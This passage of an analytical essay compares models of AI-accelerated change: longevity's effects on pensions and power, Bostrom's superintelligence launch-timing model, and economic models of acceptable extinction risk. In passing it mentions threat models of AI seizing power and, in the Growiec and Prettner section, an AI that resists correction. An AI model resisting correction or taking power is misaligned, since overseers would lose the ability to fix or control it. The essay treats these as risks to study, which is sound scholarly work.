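MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development in such a period a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it would greatly affect how good life is now and in the future. Their long list includes AI seizing power, people using AI to seize power, new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

Several of the challenges involve biology. Cheaper gene synthesis would make it easier to engineer a pandemic, and very precise manufacturing could produce mirror bacteria. Advances in neuroscience might let people change what they want or believe. For example, a religious believer could make their own faith and their children's much harder to weaken by argument.

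But their paper presents longer life only as a benefit. Amodei does count it as a possible danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though the warning takes up one paragraph of an essay that Fortune (2026) put at 20,000 words. He says that a century of medical progress in a few years could greatly lengthen life and perhaps let people raise human intelligence or radically alter human biology. He hopes this will turn out well but warns that it could "go very wrong". His example is an attempt to make people smarter that also makes them more unstable or power-hungry. He doesn't explain how longer life itself could do harm.

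### Cooperation when the rules keep changing

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk and cooperation, gives a more general reason why speed is dangerous. People cooperate when they expect the rules and rewards to stay the same long enough for them to benefit from cooperating. Rapid change can remove that expectation even if nobody becomes more selfish.

Consider a game in which two countries agree to enforce costly safety rules in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and check on each other every five years. In each five-year period, each country gets 3 points if both enforce the rules and 1 point if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Once either country cheats, both ignore the rules in every later period.

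Let $p$ be the chance that the agreement still matters at the next check. Cheating is worth $5+p+p^2+\dots$ points, while complying is worth $3+3p+3p^2+\dots$. Complying is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-p}\;\ge\;5+\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which means that $p$ must be at least one half.

Now suppose there is a 3% chance each year that some new technology will make the agreement irrelevant. The chance that it survives five years is $0.97^5$, or 86%, so both countries do better by complying. If technology moves ten times faster, five years bring as much change as fifty did before. The chance of survival falls to $0.97^{50}$, or 22%, and both do better by cheating. If the countries checked every six months instead of every five years, the chance that the agreement survives until the next check would return to 86%. The incentive to comply therefore depends on how fast technology changes compared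 with how often the countries can check and respond.

The game rests on the optimistic assumption that both countries know the odds. Manheim worries more about situations in which they don't know the odds, the rewards, or what the other side believes about either. Each might then cheat because it fears that the other is about to.

He doesn't think all progress has this effect. He thinks society should welcome progress in longevity and the treatment of disease, as in housing and energy, and he reserves his strongest warnings for technologies such as advanced AI. This seems right for a steady gain of a few years of life, which any pension ministry can plan for, but less so for a new treatment for ageing, because for a long time nobody would know whether it added five years or fifty.

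### What sudden longevity would do to pensions

In most state pension systems, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. The Economic Strategy Group's *Will Population Aging Push Us over a Fiscal Cliff* (2026) explains that these programmes move towards deficit as the number of retirees per worker rises. Suppose everyone starts work at 20, each age group is the same size and the pension is half the average wage.

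| Age at death | Share of wages needed if people retire at 65 | Retirement age that would keep the share at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 22% | 65 |
| 105 | 44% | 79 |
| 150 | 94% | 110 |

The table shows the system's final state, but the cost would build up gradually. If a treatment stopped all deaths among pensioners tomorrow, there would be 50% more pensioners after ten years, and workers would have to pay 33% of their wages for pensions. To keep the rate at 22%, the government would have to raise the retirement age from 65 to about 72 within those ten years.

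No democracy has raised its retirement age nearly that fast. In 2023, more than a million people marched in France against an increase from 62 to 64. Denmark has one of the most flexible systems. It ties the retirement age to life expectancy, but the age can rise by at most one year every five years, and people get 15 years' notice.

Private pension funds would be in trouble sooner, because they have to set aside money for the pensions they have promised. At 3% interest, paying someone for 40 years instead of 20 takes about 55% more money at the start. The fund would need that money as soon as its actuaries accepted the forecast of longer lives.

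Amodei expects better health to relieve pension and health budgets instead. The US health programme Medicare, which mainly serves people over 65, cost 2.2% of national income in 2000 and is projected to cost 6.2% in 2050, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity. Congress's Joint Economic Committee reports that more than half of federal spending, excluding interest, will go to older people within a decade. A treatment that prevented dementia and heart failure could cut spending on care substantially, though extra years of frailty would add to it.

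Growth could help even more. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, argues that people's earnings and health matter more to Social Security, the US state pension, than the number of retirees. If wages grew by 10% a year while pensions only kept up with prices, workers in the example above could support 50% more pensioners after ten years with about 13% of their wages, less than they pay now.

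But it matters who receives the growth, so whether longer lives bankrupt pensions may depend more on tax law than on medicine. Amodei also predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and fears that most of the new wealth could go to a few people. A pension system that relies on wage taxes could then run out of money even in a very rich country. Governments would need to tax profits or wealth instead, and Amodei favours higher taxes on the rich for a similar reason.

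### Careers, inheritance and power

Raising the retirement age quickly would help pensions but leave fewer openings for younger people. If it rose from 65 to 72 over ten years, three years' worth of workers would retire in that time instead of ten, so about 70% of the usual vacancies from retirement would disappear. A growing economy can create new jobs, but a hospital would still have one head of surgery and a country one prime minister. Younger people would probably find work but wait much longer for senior posts.

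They would also wait longer to inherit. A child born when their parents are 30 inherits at 55 if the parents die at 85, but at 120 if they die at 150. In those extra 65 years, a fortune growing by 3% a year would become almost seven times larger. Death currently breaks up some fortunes by dividing them among heirs and triggering inheritance tax, and without it wealth could become more concentrated. Britain already charges inheritance tax on many trusts every ten years, since a trust doesn't die, and a fairly simple legal solution would be to tax very old fortunes in the same way.

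Political power is harder to deal with. Spain became a democracy only after Francisco Franco died in 1975, and China opened up its economy after Mao Zedong died in 1976. A leader's death doesn't always bring reform (North Korea's regime has survived two), but it is the one limit on time in office that no dictator has been able to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that permanently loyal AI soldiers and officials could keep a regime in power indefinitely. A ruler who didn't age would make this worse, because the regime wouldn't face a succession struggle that might bring it down.

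Democracies have a milder version of the problem. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life. If each joined at 50 and left at 80, a seat would open about every three years. If they stayed until 150, a seat would open about every 11 years, and a president could serve two full terms without appointing anyone. Fixed terms would solve this, but Americans would probably have to amend their constitution to adopt them.

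### If only some people get the treatment

Wealthier people already gain most from rising life expectancy. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, points out that they also get larger Social Security payments because they paid more tax while working, so the fund runs down faster when they live longer.

An expensive treatment for ageing could make this gap enormous. Suppose two people retire at 65 after paying the same contributions. One can't afford the treatment and dies at 80, after 15 years of pension. The other lives to 120 and collects for 55 years. If the government raised the retirement age to 90 to save the system, someone like the first person would pay in for a lifetime and die before collecting anything. Raising the retirement age would therefore be fair only if nearly everyone could get the treatment.

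A cheap pill could reach most people fairly quickly, but a treatment that required doctors to reprogram each patient's cells might not. Effective HIV drugs reached rich countries in 1996, and seven years later most Africans who needed them still couldn't get them. Governments would have a selfish reason to do better with ageing, because people who stay healthy can keep working and paying taxes.

### Could AI help institutions keep up?

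The main reply to all this is that AI could speed up decisions as well as research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he hopes trustworthy AI could help people anticipate and prevent the problems that rapid progress creates.

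MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI could help a great deal. It could check arguments, forecast better than human experts and test the likely effects of a law before a vote. It could also help rivals reach a deal. Two AI negotiators could see both sides' secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything else. In the game above, AI inspections every six months would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile again.

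They also accept that people should leave some problems for later. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for instance, searching for candidates by hand today achieves little. But they give several reasons not to put everything off.

Some dangers could arrive before the AI that might help with them. An engineered virus could cause a pandemic while defenses were still primitive, and a small group that used AI to take over a country would then control any better AI that came later.

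Other solutions take years however good the advice is, because countries have to negotiate treaties, politicians serve fixed terms and voters need time to change their minds. Leaders may also ignore good advice or be unable to get it. When the paper came out in 2025, American and British officials doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Removing such obstacles early could give leaders AI advice months sooner, which might matter a lot if a year brought a decade's worth of change. The paper also discusses slowing AI development to give institutions more time.

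Their most interesting reason is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the gains to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

The same reasoning applies to longer lives. Governments could agree now on rules that would take effect only if life expectancy rose by, say, more than a year annually. The retirement age could then rise faster, large fortunes could face a regular tax, and judges and leaders could serve fixed terms. Such rules would impose almost no burden if the treatments never came. A senator of 50 who expects to retire at 75 might vote for a limit of 25 years in office. After a treatment that promised another century of life, the same senator would have far more to lose from such a limit.

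## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Delaying superintelligence would give governments time to write rules like these, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to more deaths than the First World War. But superintelligence could also kill everyone if it went wrong. Bostrom's working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long people alive today should want to wait.

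Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. Some writers compare it to Russian roulette instead, but a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, while a patient who refuses surgery may die within months. The patient has to weigh the danger of the operation against the danger of the disease, and may also ask whether a better surgeon will be available next year. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if it is never built.

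That answer depends on the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts for this paper. Everyone now alive would die in either case, but after ordinary deaths there would still be children and grandchildren. On the person-affecting view, that difference doesn't matter in itself.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options, an immediate launch or none at all. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. After a successful launch, everyone would have the mortality hazard of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is $x$, launching raises life expectancy when

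$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

The model tolerates a risk of death as high as 97% because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without launching. Most people would refuse that bet, and later versions of the model partly allow for this. Bostrom told one critic that the 97% figure was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, not how much risk is acceptable.

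If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the bar would drop to 33%. In the simplified life table used earlier for Amodei's forecast, preventing half of all deaths at every age added only about seven years, which would put the bar at 15%. The 97% bar therefore depends on AI stopping ageing altogether, the medical claim with the least evidence behind it.

### How long to wait

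Waiting makes sense if safety researchers use the time to reduce the risk. Let $m_0$ be the mortality hazard before launch and $m_1$ the lower hazard afterwards. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate $k$, so that after $t$ years it is $p(t)=p_0e^{-kt}$. Expected remaining life is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-p(t)}{m_1}.$$

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the $1/m_1$ years that follow.

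To find the best date, compare the gain and loss from waiting slightly longer. For each year of waiting, the risk falls by about $kp$, which is worth $kp/m_1$ years of life, and people also live through the year itself. But they have a chance $m_0$ of dying first and missing a launch worth $(1-p)/m_1$ years. The gain and loss are equal when

$$\frac{kp}{m_1}+1=\frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}.$$

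The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to $p^*$, or immediately if it is already lower. Bostrom gets the same result in his Appendix A by setting the derivative of $E(t)$ to zero. He writes it as a waiting time, using $r$ for the rate that appears here as $k$:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

With $m_0=1/40$, $m_1=1/1400$ and $k=0.1$, launching on the best possible date still means accepting about a 19% risk of extinction. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. (Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because the risk there falls by exactly 10% each year, which makes $k$ about 0.105.) Life expectancy on this plan is about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

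When the risk is 50%, another year of safety work cuts it by about five percentage points, which adds about 70 years of expected life. But waiting that year also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch worth 700 years, an expected loss of about 18 years. When the risk is only 10%, another year of work gains about 15 years and loses about 32.

The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect. These are the best waits for a starting risk of 50%.

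| Fall in risk each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months |

If safety research is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to wait longer. If it is very slow, people die while waiting and gain little safety. When research progresses at 1% a year, launching is better than waiting under the formula at any risk below about 69%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research is slow but not useless.

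### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
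| Life after launch is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones, and an ordinary 40 years about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice the value of the life people already expect, and the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%.

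A better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. In Bostrom's model, even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk should wait about three and a half years, until the risk fell to 34%. This is because a better life also makes it more important to reach it, and a short wait improves the odds.

The last complication is that people dislike gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to double their remaining years if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. This lengthens the wait before launch a little, but if the risk starts at 50%, it is still about 21% at launch.

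These refinements change the values in the middle column by only a few years. The starting risk and the speed of safety research matter much more, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

### Why he would hurry and then pause

So far the model treats every year of safety research as equally useful. But Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they can study the actual system, rather than weaker systems that may work differently. They could test it in a closed environment, adjust it and use its abilities to help with safety. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

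In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers can already build superintelligence. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A 50% risk would fall to 35% in under four months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The best pause is under four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 50% and 6.3 years for 80%. Each of these pauses ends when the assumed rate of progress drops, so their lengths mostly reflect his assumptions.

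Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk is 50%, and research on weaker systems cuts it by 5% a year. If developers could go as fast as they liked, the best plan would be to build superintelligence at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before they could otherwise have built it. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It doesn't hold for every risk level. With a starting risk of 95%, the best launch date in the same scenario is five years after superintelligence becomes available.

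The advice to hurry assumes that an unlaunched superintelligence stays harmless while researchers study it, and that its owners actually pause. Bostrom acknowledges that companies lead one another by a few months. A company with a four-month lead that paused for 1.3 years would no longer decide when to launch. If companies are unlikely to pause, there is much less reason to hurry.

Bostrom also considers what to do if nobody knows how risky the system is. In this version, the risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers test the system each time they make it another 20% safer. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

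Even tests this crude help, because the launch date can depend on the results. In a scenario with superintelligence five years away and safety progress of 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, good results bring the average launch forward by two years. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to hold off launching after a bad result.

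A badly designed pause could make things worse. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because leaders who are neither old nor ill have little personal reason to end it, and their successors may feel the same. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to voluntarily use up its lead on safety, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He prefers this to a government ban, though a short agreement between countries might work if two projects were equally advanced. Anthropic's slowdown later in 2026 resembled the voluntary approach.

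### Old and young people have different best dates

The model's death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant hazard of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is 0.75%, or 62 million deaths in a population of 8.3 billion. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years of life left, because most people now alive will die when they are much older.

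Bostrom doesn't make this correction, but his method allows it. As today's population ages, its yearly death rate would rise to just over 1% in about 17 years. If we use these rates instead of a yearly death rate of 2.5%, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% increases from 9.5 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 9%. If people discount the future and expect life after launch to be twice as good, the correction lengthens the wait by less, from under 7 years to between 10 and 11.

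An average also hides large differences between people. On the simplified life table from earlier, an 85-year-old should want to launch immediately at a 50% risk, while a 40-year-old should want to wait about 19 years.

Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks it favours an earlier launch. Many philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The old, sick and poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait long. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

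This depends on who counts as worse off. An 85-year-old has already had a long life, while a 10-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had almost none. Bostrom rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim to more life just because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment. There is only one dose, and the younger one doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. That is plausible, but both would die at the same age without the dose, so we can infer little from the example about a choice that could take 70 years of life from a child to give an 85-year-old a chance at more.

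### If medicine improves first

People would lose far less by waiting to launch superintelligence if they had already stopped dying of old age. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment expected to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Safety researchers would gain four extra decades with little added risk to people alive today.

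When developers can already build superintelligence and the risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls immediately to its post-launch level. If people also discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it grows to about 15 years. Bostrom thinks people would eventually want to launch for a better life even if nobody died.

If AI short of superintelligence could slow ageing, people could get the main benefit in Bostrom's model without risking a launch. This matters a great deal for Amodei's forecast, in which powerful AI delivers the cures. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, complained that he never estimates how likely such AI is to slow ageing. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

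Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly without superintelligence, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach people around the world. But treatments designed by superintelligence might face the same delays, yet his model lowers the death rate on the day of the launch. Adding a ten-year lag hardly changes the best launch date in the basic model, because the lag follows the launch whenever it happens, but it does change who benefits. On the simplified life table, only about one in six 85-year-olds lives another ten years, so even an immediate launch would come too late for most people that age, who have the strongest reason to want one.

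### If the world stays dangerous after the launch

Bostrom gets the figure of 1,400 years by assuming that people will be at least as safe after a successful launch as 20-year-olds in rich countries are today. He thinks this is cautious, since superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. But a launch could succeed in his sense and still leave people with unstable governments, new weapons and rulers who never age.

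The following calculation adds to Bostrom's model a constant yearly chance $s$ of dying because of such instability, which he does not include. Life expectancy after launch then becomes $1/(m_1+s)$.

| Added chance of death each year | Life expectancy after launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% |
| 0.5% | 175 years | 77% |
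| 1% | 93 years | 57% |
| 2% | 48 years | 17% |

An added danger of 0.5% a year removes about 90% of the years gained by launching, because people would face it for centuries. It also raises the best wait from 9.5 to just under 12 years, given a starting risk of 50% that falls by about 10% a year. If governments could use that time to cut the added danger to 0.1% a year, life expectancy after a successful launch would more than triple. Time spent preparing institutions could therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the AI itself safer.

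This result depends on the danger lasting. If it disappeared after ten years, life expectancy would still be about 1,330 years. The world without superintelligence could be unstable too. If it faced the same 0.5% annual risk, life expectancy there would fall from 40 years to about 33, and the highest acceptable risk from launching would rise from 77% to 81%.

The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One LessWrong commenter thought a more likely failure was an AI that obeyed a few powerful people and let them dominate everyone else forever. If life after launch could be worse than death, even a fairly small chance of such a life could outweigh centuries of good life.

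### Who should decide

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

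The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong, that the analysis leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a social planner schedule the surgery. Bostrom answered that advisers can work out the consequences of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so knowing which way to nudge them is useful.

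Separating the analysis from the decision is fair. But consent is a harder problem here than in surgery, because launching today for the 85-year-old who wants it would also risk the life of the 40-year-old who wants to wait. Higher average life expectancy doesn't settle whether the 85-year-old may impose that risk on the 40-year-old.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. By that measure, a 19% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve a launch that was certain to kill 19% of people. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such a launch would also produce very unequal outcomes. Both replies appeal to moral considerations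 that life expectancy leaves out.

### People who don't want 1,400 years

Haggstrom doubts that most people's wishes resemble those in the model. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. A LessWrong commenter made the related point that many religious and conservative people find the idea of biological immortality repellent.

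Bostrom discusses a milder version of this attitude, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. He accepts that this view would justify a much longer wait, because old people would gain little from a launch and young people could lose a normal life. But he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss that now tend to come with it. People restored to youthful health, with their friends still alive, might want to keep living.

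His evidence is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value staying alive, even in poor health. But it also means that those patients valued a year in their present condition at least as much as eleven months in excellent health. For life after a launch to be twice as good, as several of his tables assume, most of the improvement would have to come from something other than better health.

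The study also didn't measure people's willingness to gamble. Someone might want to live as long as possible and still refuse to take a 20% chance of killing everyone they know. For someone who wanted only 20 more healthy years, as in the earlier example, launching would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 33%, or lower if they disliked gambling.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Many people care about more than their own lifespan. Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children is a reason to wait, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who have less time. In the paper he guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out. He also thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better.

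Wanting humanity to survive is harder to cancel out. Another commenter, habryka, imagined that everyone became infertile but lived out their lives happily. Nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet almost nothing would be wrong with it on the paper's version of the person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. That may be true, but people can put their own families first and still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

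Haggstrom suspects that the narrow focus gives Bostrom deniability, since he can present the argument for haste and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom told Kulveit that he wouldn't argue that this view is the correct one, but that it might be one of several views in a more complete ethics. The paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its slogan is phrased as general advice, and readers could easily remember it without the conditions.

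Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One LessWrong reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months in Bostrom's version to 11 years in the reader's. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

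## Weighing speed by economic welfare and by future generations

Bostrom's timing model counts years of life, and only those of people already alive. Economists also count what people can afford to consume, and many philosophers count everyone who might ever live. Counting either can greatly change how much danger seems worth accepting.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when people should keep using an AI that could make everyone rich or kill everyone. He first published the calculations in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simplest version, each year of running the AI raises consumption per person by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones admits is made up. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and any survivors keep the higher living standard permanently.

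Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times their average yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, so the planner should start using it. But as people get richer, staying alive becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the same 1% risk is as bad as losing 10% of consumption, which cancels the gain from AI, and the planner should stop.

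How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, $\gamma$. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before when $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth when it is 3. If $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

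$$v(c)=6+\ln c \;\;(\gamma=1), \qquad v(c)=7c-1 \;\;(\gamma=2).$$

Both formulas give 6 today. To reach 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold in the first case but only 1.57-fold in the second.

| $\gamma$ | Years the planner runs the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

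If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the cost would be 12% of consumption from the start and the planner would never run the AI at any of these values, yet nobody knows the risk nearly well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to accept the risk. When $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. Even at a risk of 2% a year, this person would want to run the AI for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would want it left off. Bostrom's model produces a similar conflict between old and young.

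### Why longer life changes the answer

In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once when people switch the AI on. He also lets the AI reduce the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk that the planner should accept.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
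|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit, and Americans are already fairly close to it. Even infinite wealth then justifies only a small risk of extinction. The model sets no such limit on the value of longer life, because a second century is worth as much as the first apart from discounting. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change people's chance of being alive.

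A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so with a 1% yearly chance of death, a life is worth $1/(0.01+0.01)=50$ discounted years. Halving the chance of death raises this to about 67. A planner who cared only about length of life would therefore accept a 25% risk, because three-quarters of 67 is 50. With $\gamma$ at 2, the full model gives 26% even if the AI adds nothing to economic growth. Longer life, rather than greater wealth, therefore accounts for almost all of the 29% acceptable risk in the table.

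But halving mortality doubles life expectancy only because Jones assumes the chance of dying is the same at every age. In the simplified life table used earlier, halving mortality raised life expectancy by only about 9%. With a gain that small, the acceptable risk at $\gamma=2$ would fall from 29% to about 9%. As in Bostrom's model, accepting a large risk makes sense only if AI slows ageing itself.

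More concern for future generations makes the planner cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves mortality and the planner hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case rises above 90%. Jones explains this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. If they live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and so does total welfare, which would justify a 50% risk of extinction. This calculation treats every additional person as a gain and leaves out crowding. Cafaro, who thinks eight billion people are already too many, would count much of the increase as a loss.

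Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. His model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, although he recognises that many people think extinction is worse.

### Why another model allows so little risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a similar method in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach a much more cautious conclusion. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They suppose that AI takes over all important decisions and raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A planner who discounts the future by 3% a year should then accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if $\gamma$ is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2.

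The last two figures are far below Jones's, mainly because of how the two economists value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely better than death. When $\gamma$ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones takes a value of six years' consumption from American data. If they used Jones's value and changed nothing else, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their finding that a planner should accept almost no risk is therefore much less secure than it looks.

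Their argument for spending more on safety is stronger. When $\gamma$ is 1, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. In an economy growing by 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% would return to their original standard of living in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. Actual spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of world output.

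Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change. Extinction might then come decades after the takeover. A planner with $\gamma=1$ would accept even certain extinction in exchange for the growth, as long as it came at least 42 years later. Few people would agree to that, which is a good reason to distrust $\gamma=1$ here, the 3% discount rate, or both.

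They don't model longer life, which matters because they list Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI as 10 to 25%. Jones's planner would not accept a risk that high for growth alone when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, but would accept a slightly higher one for growth and doubled lifespans. On these assumptions, the economic case for taking such a risk depends almost entirely on AI extending life.

### Could going faster be safer?

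Jones assumes that people could avoid the danger by leaving the AI off. But some dangerous technologies already exist, and halting progress wouldn't remove them. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI, use this to argue that faster progress can make humanity safer.

Suppose scientists already know how to engineer a deadly virus but need another 50 years of progress to learn how to stop one. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year until then, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78%. If progress stops, the danger never ends and extinction eventually becomes certain.

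In general, let $A$ be the level of technology and $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk at that level. The total risk is

$$X=\int \delta(A)\left(\frac{dA}{dt}\right)^{-1}dA,$$

and the chance of surviving is $e^{-X}$. The term $dA/dt$ is the speed of progress. Doubling it halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk taken there.

This helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could, because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Poor countries often accept dirty air as they industrialise and clean it up once they can afford to, and extinction risk might rise and fall in the same way. In their model, long-run survival is possible only if $\gamma$ is above 1, so that people lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough to spend much more on protection.

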